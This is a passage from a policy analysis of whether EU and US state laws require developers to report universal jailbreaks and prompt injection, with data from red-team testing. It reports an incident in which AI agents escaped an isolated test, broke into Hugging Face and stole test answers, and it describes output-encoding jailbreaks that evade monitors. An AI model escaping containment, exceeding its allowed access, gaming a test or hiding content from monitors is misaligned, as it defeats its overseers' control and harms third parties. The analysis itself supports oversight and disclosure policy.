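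Microsoft went further in its *Digital Defense Report 2022*, which covers the year to June 2022. It observed that groups based in China were using more zero-days, and judged that the increase "likely" reflected the first full year of the reporting rules. It listed five flaws that such groups had exploited in products from SolarWinds, Zoho, Atlassian and Microsoft.

Five cases without a comparison group cannot establish the cause, and some of the dates fit badly. Attackers were using the SolarWinds flaw by July 2021, before the rules took effect. Someone demonstrated the flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email software at a Chinese hacking contest in October 2021, and attackers used it within days. That timing looks suspicious, but the attackers could have learned of the flaw through the contest rather than the ministry.

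Later counts do not show a steady rise either. Mandiant, a security company that Google bought in 2022, found that Chinese state groups exploited eight zero-days in 2021 and seven in 2022. Google counted 12 in 2023 and five in 2024. These totals are small and include only attacks that were detected and traced to China. They do not show whether the rules helped Chinese hackers or made little difference.

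A stronger test would compare flaws reported to the ministry with similar flaws that were not, and check which group attackers used sooner. Only the Chinese authorities have the data to do this. It is well documented that the reports can reach an intelligence service, but the evidence that they have caused more attacks is mainly timing and Microsoft's judgement.

### How many reports would discovery produce?

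The number of flaws is another reason to be wary of a discovery trigger. The CVE list, an international catalogue of publicly known flaws, gained about 48,000 entries in 2025, or around 130 a day. That was roughly a fifth more than it gained in 2024.

Far fewer flaws are known to have been exploited. VulnCheck, a company that collects evidence of attacks from many public sources, found 884 flaws for which the first such evidence appeared in 2025, or between two and three a day. As a rough estimate, a discovery trigger might bring in more than 50 times as many reports, based on 48,000 flaws compared with 884. This comparison does not give the exact share of 2025's flaws that attackers used, because some of the 884 were years old.

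Even that comparison leaves out flaws that companies find and repair without publishing them. But many published flaws are in products that the EU law does not cover, and a legislator could restrict the duty to severe or exploitable flaws. The figures are therefore a good argument against making companies report everything they find, but a weaker one against a narrower rule.

Estimates of the share of flaws that attackers ever use vary widely with the data used. Ruohonen (2026), in *The Baby Steps of the European Union Vulnerability Database*, counted 1,510 actively exploited vulnerabilities in ENISA's public database. The CVE list held more than 300,000 flaws by the end of 2025, which would make the share about 0.5%. The Cyentia Institute, a research firm, used a much broader collection of attack records in 2024 and estimated about 6%. The second figure is 12 times the first, but both mean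 that attackers have left no visible trace of using most published flaws.

The exploited flaws in the European database also tend to be serious. Ruohonen found median severity scores well above eight on a ten-point scale. Another scoring system estimates the probability that a flaw will be attacked within the next 30 days. The median for exploited flaws was 73%, far higher than for the flaws that European authorities had helped to coordinate.

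Ruohonen looked at the scores after the flaws were already on the exploited list, and evidence of attacks can itself raise a score. The data therefore cannot show that authorities could pick out the dangerous flaws in advance and require reports on those alone. He leaves open whether the scores can predict which flaws will join the list.

### How quickly do attackers use a flaw?

The average time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023, according to Mandiant. VulnCheck found that about 24% of exploited flaws in 2024, and 29% in 2025, already had evidence of an attack on or before the day they were published in the CVE list.

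Neither measure is quite right for a reporting law, because both start at publication. A duty triggered by discovery would begin when the manufacturer learned about the flaw, which may be months earlier. Researchers usually keep the flaw private while the manufacturer prepares a fix, and often publish it on the day the fix is released. The relevant figure is how often attackers exploit flaws during that private period, but public databases rarely record when the period began.

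Manufacturers first hear about some zero-days because someone is already using them, so the duty to report would begin at almost the same moment under either trigger. A discovery trigger can produce an earlier report only when the manufacturer knows about the flaw before any attacker uses it, as in the router example.

AI has made it much cheaper to turn a published flaw into a working attack. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah et al., 2025) describes a system of cooperating AI agents that reads a CVE entry, rebuilds the vulnerable software, then writes and tests an exploit. The system succeeded with 428 of 841 recent flaws, at an average cost of $2.77 each. Before such tools existed, this was skilled work that could take days.

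It is unclear how much of the shorter time is due to AI, because the figures for 2025 do not separate exploits written by AI from those written by people. Most of the fall in Mandiant's average had happened by 2023, before AI systems could write exploits reliably. If an attack came before the flaw was published, an AI system cannot have built it from the published entry, although AI might have helped to find the flaw. Exploits that are easier to write should shorten the time further, particularly for obscure products that attackers once found too much trouble.

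The case for early warning is stronger if attackers need only days or hours to exploit a flaw. Authorities who receive a report only after there is evidence of an attack then have little time to act before it spreads. The case for secrecy is also stronger, because someone who steals a report could quickly build an exploit from a brief description.

### Why "seen exploited" undercounts

A flaw appears on a list of exploited vulnerabilities only after someone detects an attack, works out which flaw the attacker used and discloses it. Each step can fail. A spy who uses a flaw against a few carefully chosen targets may go undetected. A company that discovers a break-in may restore its systems without investigating the cause, or may find the cause and keep quiet to protect its reputation.

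Detection also depends on the product. Security companies watch widely used systems such as Windows closely, while a home router or an industrial controller may record little of what happens to it. Lists of exploited flaws can also omit attacks for administrative reasons. CISA's catalogue accepts only flaws with a CVE number, so it leaves out attacks on unregistered flaws.

*Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2012) showed how much exploitation can go unnoticed. The researchers searched records of files downloaded to 11 million Windows computers for known exploits that were in circulation before anyone had published the flaw. They found 18 flaws that attackers had used before publication, including 11 that nobody had previously known were zero-days. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average before the flaws were published. Detection has improved since then, but the researchers could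 find these attacks only because someone had kept the records and later learned what to look for.

The dates in exploitation statistics have the same weakness. They mark the first attack that somebody noticed, which may come long after the attacks began. If attackers secretly used a flaw for six months before it was published, and an analyst first spotted them a week after publication, the flaw would count as having taken a week to exploit.

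There is a more recent sign of the problem in the European database, where Ruohonen found 1,291 flaws that ENISA or national CSIRTs had coordinated. None of them was also on the list of exploited flaws. Ruohonen suspects that the authorities had not been checking whether anyone was exploiting them, though manufacturers may have fixed them all before anyone attacked. He also notes that large companies such as Microsoft, Apple and Cisco registered many of the flaws on the exploited list, and that there is little documentation of how companies decide that a flaw belongs there. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the manufacturer is the first to decide whether a flaw is being exploited, and deciding that it is starts the 24-hour deadline for reporting.

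## Which jailbreaks must be reported under the laws now in force?

Confirming a universal jailbreak does not by itself require a developer to file an incident report under either of the EU laws discussed here or the American state laws on frontier AI. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report once a malicious actor has exploited a flaw. The EU AI Act requires one after serious harm, and the laws of California, New York and Illinois mostly require one after deaths, injuries or very large losses.

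The table applies these laws to the five test cases. "Settled" means that a law's wording leaves little room for argument, whether or not a court has ruled on the point. The three states share a column because they use the same definition of a reportable incident.

| Case | Cyber Resilience Act | EU AI Act | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. A tester privately reports a universal jailbreak | No (settled) | No incident report (settled), but perhaps an updated risk report (arguable) | No (settled) |
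| B. Someone posts the jailbreak publicly | No (settled) | Same as case A | No (settled) |
| C. Logs show an account using it to seek help with a weapon | Probably not (arguable) | Same as case A, unless serious harm follows | Probably not (arguable) |
| D. Someone defeats the safeguards of an open-weight model | No, if they run it on their own machine (settled) | Same as case A, unless serious harm follows | No, unless a catastrophe follows (settled) |
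| E. A web page makes an installed agent leak a user's files | Yes, if an attacker did it (close to settled) | Perhaps (arguable) | No (settled) |

### Which AI models does the Cyber Resilience Act cover?

A chatbot that people use only through a browser generally falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act, unless it supports another product. Under the final guidance, quoted by Lewis Silkin, software that runs remotely and "is merely accessed by the user" does not count as a product on that basis alone. The European Commission takes the same view in its FAQs of standalone software-as-a-service, meaning programs that the vendor runs and customers use over the internet.

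The answer changes when the developer also offers an app because, according to Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the guidance, an app installed on a phone is a product, as is a browser extension. An installed app can also bring the developer's servers within the Act. The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) treat remote processing as part of a product if the manufacturer is responsible for the software that does the processing and the product could not perform one of its functions without that processing. A chatbot app seems to meet both conditions, because it sends each question to the developer's model and cannot answer on its own. Recital 11 gives a similar example of a mobile app that needs an interface or a database from a service its manufacturer developed.

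A jailbreak typed into the phone app is therefore an attack on a covered product, but the same words typed into the website may not be, although the same model answers both. If the developer found malicious use only on the website, it would have to decide whether this counted as exploiting the flaw in its app. Under the rule on shared components, only exploitation in the manufacturer's own product counts. By analogy, the developer could ignore misuse on the website, but that rule concerns a different situation.

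The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) read the scope more broadly. Its article of 3 December 2025 treated AI recruiting software that a company provides through a cloud platform as a product under the Act. The Commission published the first version of its FAQs on the same day, and its answer on standalone services supports the narrower reading, as does the final guidance of July 2026.

Many businesses build products around a model someone else developed. *AI in every product*, an article from another law firm, CMS, says the manufacturer is whoever integrates the model and sells the product under its own name. It makes little difference whether that business downloads an open model or rents a commercial one through an API, a connection that lets one program use another.

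It is less clear whether the company that rents out the model must report. Recital 12 excludes cloud services designed and developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility, and a general model that a large laboratory sells to thousands of customers seems to fit that description. The laboratory would then not have to report when someone exploits a flaw in a customer's product. The customer might have to, even though it did not build the safeguards and may know little about them. CMS points out that an update from the model's provider can change a product's security overnight.

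#### Downloadable weights

The Act defines software as the part of an information system that "consists of computer code". The European Commission's draft guidance of March 2026 explains that computer code generally means either machine code, which a processor executes directly, or source code, which people write in a programming language. Both are sets of instructions. A model's weights are numbers that a separate program reads to calculate the model's answers, so on a strict reading they are data, not software. Recital 17 refers to "software and data" that people share openly, which also suggests that lawmakers distinguished between the two.

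A looser reading is possible, because the weights determine what the program does, much as instructions would, and people who download a model usually also get code for running it. Some model files also contain ordinary code. CMS mentions around 100 models on a large public repository that ran malicious code as soon as someone loaded them. Those files would meet even the strict definition, but the danger came from hidden malware rather than a failed safeguard.

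Even if weights are software, the developer may not have placed them on the market. Orrick explains that the Act generally doesn't cover free and open-source software that is given away. The Act can apply if the supplier uses the software to make money from other products or services, or requires users' personal data for purposes such as advertising. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract customers to its paid hosting service falls somewhere between these two cases.

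Some open-weight models probably also fall outside the Act's definition of open source, which requires openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the software. Some developers release weights under licences that forbid certain uses, and many keep their training code private. The Commission has said that it may publish further guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together, and it could settle these points there.

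### Is a failed safeguard a vulnerability?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" of a product that a cyber threat can exploit. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent but does so when someone rephrases the question has a weakness in the everyday sense. It is harder to say whether a "cyber threat" is involved. The Act takes that term from an earlier EU law, where it means anything that could damage, disrupt or otherwise adversely affect information systems, their users and other people. A jailbreak leaves the developer's servers working normally. It may lead to harm to other people, but through a weapon or a crime rather than the failure of a computer system.

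The best support for a broad reading is in recital 51, which accompanies the European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024). High-risk systems are those that the AI Act regulates most strictly, such as software that screens job applicants. The recital says that manufacturers of these systems should consider attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, behaviour or performance. It lists adversarial attacks among the "AI specific vulnerabilities". An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model go wrong, and a jailbreak fits that description well. Lawmakers therefore accepted that how a model responds to its inputs can be a vulnerability.

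But the recital concerns high-risk systems, and a general chatbot usually isn't one. A customer using their own account is also not obviously an "unauthorised third party", a phrase that also appears in Article 15 of the AI Act, which sets security requirements for high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that Article 15's list of vulnerabilities suits AI agents poorly. The paper adds that another part of the Act partly fills the gap by requiring providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

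The Cyber Resilience Act also defines reasonably foreseeable misuse, separately from vulnerabilities, as use that the manufacturer did not intend but could have expected from human behaviour. If a customer talks a chatbot into giving forbidden help, that fits the definition of misuse at least as well as the definition of a vulnerability, and the Act does not require misuse to be reported.

The Act's purpose, which is cybersecurity, supports the same conclusion. In EU law, a cybersecurity incident is an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. When a jailbroken model gives a customer dangerous advice, nobody has stolen or altered any data. One could reasonably argue that the jailbreak compromises the integrity of the service by making it do what its owner set it up not to do, but that stretches a term that normally refers to tampering.

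The Act's other reporting duty, for severe incidents, raises the same issue. The text in Springlex covers incidents that affect a product's ability to protect "sensitive or important data or functions". A safeguard is a function, and a jailbreak defeats it, but recital 68 describes severe incidents as ones that affect how the manufacturer develops, produces or maintains its products, such as malicious code in an update. A customer who jailbreaks a chatbot in conversation doesn't affect any of these processes.

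### Whose permission does the customer need?

Even if a failed safeguard is a vulnerability, the exploitation must have happened without the system owner's permission. In case C, a customer uses a jailbreak from their own account to ask for help with a weapon, and whether they had the owner's permission depends on which system the law refers to.

If the system is the customer's own phone, the customer has agreed to the use. If it is the developer's servers, the developer gave the customer access, but its terms of use forbid such requests. The definition does not specify whether permission to use a system ends when someone uses it for a forbidden purpose.

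A valid login does not give a user permission to do everything that a flaw makes possible, which helps the case for reporting. If a bank customer found a way to see other people's accounts through the bank's app, nobody would say that the bank had permitted it, even though the customer had a valid login.

The comparison is imperfect, though, because the bank's customer reaches other people's information, while the chatbot's customer gets an answer that the model wrote for them. It would be unusual to call a conversation a "security breach", recital 68's term for active exploitation, when it exposes nobody's data and nobody has yet acted on it. The broad reading is also awkward because the Act sets no minimum severity for exploited flaws, so a developer would have to report even a trivial jailbreak once it learned that one malicious customer had used it through the app. Case C is therefore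 probably not reportable, although the text does not rule out the broad reading.

Case D is easier. A person who runs an open-weight model on their own computer owns the system, like the criminal who practises on a router he bought, so the owner has given permission however dangerous the model's answers are. The result would be different if a company had built the model into its own service and an outsider attacked that service.

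### Why prompt injection fits the definition

In case E, the manufacturer must report the attack. The agent is a product because the user installed it on their own computer. The attacker is not the system's owner, and the user never agreed to the leak. The attack compromises the confidentiality of data, which the Act is meant to protect.

It may be less obvious who the manufacturer is. CMS says that with commercial models this kind of vulnerability typically arises from how a business integrates the model into its product, rather than from the model itself. The duty would then fall on the company that sells the agent. A laboratory that only rents out the model may have no duty, although it is best able to train the model to ignore such instructions.

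The duty would not apply if a researcher had planted the instructions in good faith to test the agent, because recital 68 would exempt the finding. The Act would probably not cover the agent if it ran entirely on the developer's servers and the user reached it only through a browser, even if it leaked the same files from the user's online storage.

### What must developers report under the EU AI Act?

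The AI Act regulates AI models directly, so it applies whether people use a model through an app or a website. The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including companies based elsewhere. But the Act's reporting duty generally starts at a much later stage than exploitation.

The duty concerns serious incidents. Article 3(49) defines one as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of four results:

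- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition covers harm that has happened, not near misses. But the word "indirectly" widens it. If the person in case C built a weapon with the model's help and killed someone, the developer could not avoid reporting on the grounds that a human had carried out the attack. The developer could only report the death, though, if it found out that its model had been involved.

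Article 55 places the duty on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable ones. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, explains that this includes every frontier company that has used at least 10^25 calculations to train a model available in the EU, unless the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, gives it a waiver. Developers of open-weight models at this level have the same duty, so the Act covers the developer in case D, although that developer may never learn of an incident.

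Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts a reporting duty as enforceable in practice only if it has four elements, including a deadline, so Article 55 is incomplete by that standard.

#### What the Code of Practice adds

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets the missing deadlines. Signatories of its safety and security chapter include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They must also send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies that have not signed, such as Meta, must show in some other way that they comply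 with the Act.

The five-day category is important because the Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity breaches, so a breach counts under the Act only if it leads to one of the four harms. The Code gives the theft of a model's weights as an example of a serious breach, which suggests that signatories should report some events before anyone has suffered physical harm. In case E, the leak of one user's files is certainly a breach and may also infringe data protection rules, but it is debatable whether it is serious enough to report.

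The Code mentions failed safeguards and near misses, but mainly as details to include in reports about other events. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) lists the required contents, including the chain of events, a root cause analysis and any patterns the company has noticed since release. Under the Code, the analysis should cover any circumvention of the model's safety measures, and relevant patterns can include, for example, data on near misses. The AI Office would therefore learn about a jailbreak that contributed to a death only after the death had occurred.

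The AI Office might also learn about a jailbreak earlier from an updated risk report. By the time they release a model, signatories must give the Office a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable. They must update it if they have good reason to think that the explanation no longer holds, and the Code lists near misses as one such reason. For example, if a developer had argued that its model's knowledge of biology was an acceptable risk because safeguards would stop people from misusing it, a confirmed universal jailbreak would undermine that argument.

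This is the closest that the EU's rules come to a discovery trigger, but the developer decides whether the jailbreak has undermined its explanation. If the developer can fix the flaw within a few days, it may reasonably conclude that the explanation still holds. The update is also designed to keep the regulator's information about the model accurate, not to serve as an alert the way an incident report does.

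#### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to general-purpose models released on or after that date, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

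The EU amended the AI Act shortly before those powers began. The amendments, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. They postponed most requirements for high-risk systems. The National Law Review notes that they did not postpone the reporting and systemic-risk duties for the largest models.

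The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A regulator with this power can ask a company about a jailbreak even if the company had no duty to report it, but only if the regulator already knows or suspects that the jailbreak exists.

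### What do California, New York and Illinois require?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined the American rules in July 2026. It discusses three mandatory reporting laws, all of them state laws: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Each requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents, which all three define identically. New York's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

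| Kind of critical safety incident | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk becomes reality | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No harm necessary, but the behaviour must show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and must not occur in a test designed to elicit it |

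California's SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to report. Kodama and Chen give New York's reporting deadline as 72 hours.

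The definition does not fit jailbreaks well. Someone who uses a jailbreak does not usually access or change the model's weights, and the developer has not lost control of the model in the usual sense, because the model is doing what a user told it to do. A harmful jailbreak would therefore usually have to qualify under the catastrophic category. An attack that killed 20 people using a jailbroken model's advice could fall below that category's threshold and outside the other two categories that involve harm. Under the EU AI Act, a single death would be enough to require a report.

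The deception category concerns a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak a user tricks the model. The two can overlap, because some jailbreaks tell the model to write its answer in a code so that the classifier checking its output does not recognise the content. A model that does this is arguably using a deceptive technique to subvert its developer's monitoring. If a malicious customer used such a method in case C, the developer would have to consider whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. In case A, the exception for tests would probably apply, because the tester was deliberately trying to make the safeguards fail.

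California's law also has a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The text that Kodama and Chen quote applies only where the developer discovers that "a critical safety incident" poses such a risk, so the event must already belong to one of the four kinds. A developer whose logs showed a customer getting help with a bomb would have strong reasons to call the police, but this provision would probably not require it to.

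A company can also commit to reporting more than the law requires. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and California can fine them if they do not follow it. If a developer's framework promised to tell the government about every confirmed universal jailbreak, its duty to report would begin at discovery, and it could be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking that promise. The risk of fines may also make companies more cautious about what they promise.

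### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face, a platform where people share open-weight models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model.

OpenAI had been testing how well the models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests and confined the models to an isolated environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

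OpenAI had removed some of the safeguards itself and no user had tricked the models, so this was not a jailbreak. It is still a useful test of the state laws, because AI agents had attacked a real company outside the experiment. Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report it under any of the three laws.

The breach caused no deaths or injuries and only limited financial loss, so it does not fall into the three categories that require harm. Arnold and Llerena consider each condition of the fourth category separately. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, since they got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may just have used every available means to complete the task, and public accounts do not show whether they tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI designed the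 test to measure hacking skills, not to find out whether the models would deceive it.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena accept that autonomous hacking makes AI models more dangerous, but so do most improvements in what models can do, and this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They say that each condition was uncertain and that all of them had to be met, but they do not say that the law clearly excluded the breach.

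They also object more broadly to the definition because a developer often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the public faces a greater risk, until it has investigated. The state needs reports to get this information, so it makes little sense to require the information before the duty to report begins. Jailbreaks would raise the same problem, because a developer rarely knows at first how much real help an attacker could get. Even where a report is mandatory, the state laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

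The EU AI Act may have required a report of the same breach. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that it did, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, is more doubtful that OpenAI had to file its serious incident report.

The texts allow both views. The Code's five-day category covers serious cybersecurity breaches, and an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems seems a clear example. But the Act's definition requires one of the four harms, and stolen test answers may not amount to serious harm to property. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use only for research and development before placing them on the market. If the unreleased model had carried out the attack alone, OpenAI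 would have had a stronger argument that it had nothing to report.

The Commission has also taken an interest in incidents that do not clearly meet the definition. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, when asked about OpenAI's agents, that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI laboratories in October as the first test of the EU's enforcement of its rules. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November.

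## How often are universal jailbreaks found, and how soon are they fixed?

Skilled testers have found universal jailbreaks in many leading AI models, sometimes within hours. There is no official count, because none of the laws described above requires developers to report them. Most of the evidence comes from the testers and from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These sources contain a fair amount of information about how often testers succeed, but much less about how long fixes take.

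### What have testers found?

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, has tested safeguards for most of the leading developers. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, Davies (2025) reported that the institute's testers had broken every system they tried. Getting help with biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same result.

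Davies credits this progress to engineering work on safeguards, not to the models becoming more intelligent. Differences in capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted jailbreaks.

More detailed results appeared in 2026. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested Anthropic's defences against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other results in the table concern cyberattacks. They come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which followed on 1 September.

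| Safeguards tested | Testers and their access | Time spent | What counted as universal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (January) | Bounty participants | About 1,736 hours | Answers to all eight test questions, at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's | None |
| GPT-5.5 (April) | UK AISI, with a version representative of the released model | Six hours | Success on every malicious request OpenAI supplied | One |
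| Claude Fable 5 (June) | UK AISI, with the final safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Most or all cyberattack tasks | Answers to single questions, and partial success on longer tasks |
| Safeguards like Fable 5's, on an older model (June) | Public bounty participants, without API access | About 1,000 hours | Most or all cyberattack tasks | None, but two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| GPT-5.6 (July) | UK AISI, with a view of the safeguards' inner workings | Often a few hours | Success across many requests without a redesign for each | Found in every round |
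| Claude Fable 5.1 (September) | Trajectory Labs, a contractor | About 74 hours | Most or all cyberattack tasks | None |

These results are a poor basis for ranking the models. UK AISI said its findings on Fable 5 came from a short test with methods it was still adapting, and warned against comparing them directly with its tests of other models. Access also differed between tests. Unlike real attackers, the institute could read the reasoning of GPT-5.6's safety monitor and the exact wording of OpenAI's policy, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Participants in Anthropic's public bounty had less freedom than many attackers would, because they could not automate their attempts heavily or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

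Anthropic's January result of no universal jailbreaks depends partly on the definition of "universal". Cunningham and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field, but their headline result counted only jailbreaks that worked on all eight questions. After 30 hours of work, one participant found a method that got answers to more than five of the eight, which would arguably count as a universal jailbreak under the majority definition.

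Finding no universal jailbreaks in testing also doesn't rule them out. If every hour of testing were equally likely to succeed, zero successes in 1,736 hours would still be compatible with a rate of about one per 580 hours. Testers also differ in skill. Participants in a bounty for the previous version of these defences sent about 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the bounty later found several using automated tools and substantial effort.

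But the defences improved. Against an older design, participants found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the next design, they found one, after 100 hours. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newest version refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests, so the improvement did not come from refusing nearly everything.

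In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report the highest count. Research by one of them found "tens to hundreds" of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. Many of these may be variants of one another, because they combined simple methods that were already public. Such results are not inevitable, since the other two models did not produce them.

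Some jailbreaks also make the model much less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that one jailbreak lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32%. By contrast, the jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

### What would a discovery trigger catch?

The results above suggest that each leading developer would file perhaps a few reports a year if it had to report every universal jailbreak it confirmed on a released model, with one report covering all variants of a method. This is a rough guess based on a handful of models, and a developer that tested more fields might find more jailbreaks.

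If every variant needed its own report, a single study could produce hundreds of reports, which is still few compared with the 48,000 software flaws published in 2025. Automated searches could produce many more. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computer-chip time to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6.

The timing of the duty would matter more than the number of reports. Testers found most of the jailbreaks in the table before the public could use the model. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners on 26 June and released it publicly on 9 July. By then, OpenAI had worked on the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported. A rule covering only publicly released models would have required a report only if one of those jailbreaks still worked after release.

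A government would also learn little from a discovery trigger about flaws its own testers had found. The British authorities did not need OpenAI to tell them what their own institute had discovered, though other governments might have. Governments would learn more about flaws that developers find themselves or hear about from private researchers.

### What does it mean to fix a jailbreak?

A company usually fixes a flaw in a router by changing the faulty code. A jailbreak has no single faulty line of code, so "fixed" can mean several things.

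The narrowest fix blocks one prompt or close copies of it. This stops people who copied the prompt from a website, but someone who understands why it worked may be able to write another.

A broader fix retrains or redesigns the filters. OpenAI did this after its automated search found a strong universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. In OpenAI's tests, the jailbreak initially let an attacker get past all the safeguards and complete 10% of the tasks in CyberGym, a collection of hacking exercises. After the changes, the attacker could complete none. This shows that OpenAI stopped that attack, but not how well the new filters would resist a different one.

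Developers can also restrict access by suspending an account, reserving sensitive abilities for people whose identity they have checked, or withdrawing the model. Access rules leave the weakness in place but reduce the number of people who can exploit it. CNAS lists patching, wider corrections to the safeguards, identity checks and withdrawal among the possible responses, and argues that the choice should depend on the severity of the jailbreak.

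Stronger filters can make a model less useful to ordinary users. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that they interfere with some innocent work. It lets users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. A developer could stop a jailbreak quickly by blocking an entire subject, then spend weeks narrowing the filter to let harmless requests through. A law that required a report on the "fix" would need to specify which step counted.

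### Why may the weakness remain?

A fix may stop one method without removing the weakness that made it possible. UK AISI expected further testing of GPT-5.6 to find jailbreaks similar to those OpenAI had just addressed. Testers can also adapt old methods. For one difficult hacking task, Trajectory Labs had a jailbreak that worked against an early version of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic changed the safeguards before launch, and the testers needed five days to make the method work again.

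Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it does not claim that its defences will hold indefinitely. It promised to update the classifiers quickly if someone published a universal jailbreak. Such defences are still useful because many would-be attackers lack that expertise, and a developer may notice repeated attempts and suspend the account.

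Google and its critics disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution because fixing jailbreaks "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It relies instead on the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples.

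Both claims can be true, because a defence may work well against one known class of attack and fail against the next. OpenAI's successful defence against its own automated attack supports the critics on known methods. UK AISI's attacks on GPT-5.6 repeatedly succeeded, which supports Google's view that the general problem lasts longer. But even if Google is right, a slow repair is a poor reason to refuse reports, because the company could still use them to watch for a method, restrict access or help other developers that have the same weakness.

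### How long do fixes take?

Very few measurements exist of how long developers take to fix universal jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that secrecy agreements prevent the public and policymakers from seeing how quickly companies respond. They want developers' fix times published for each model.

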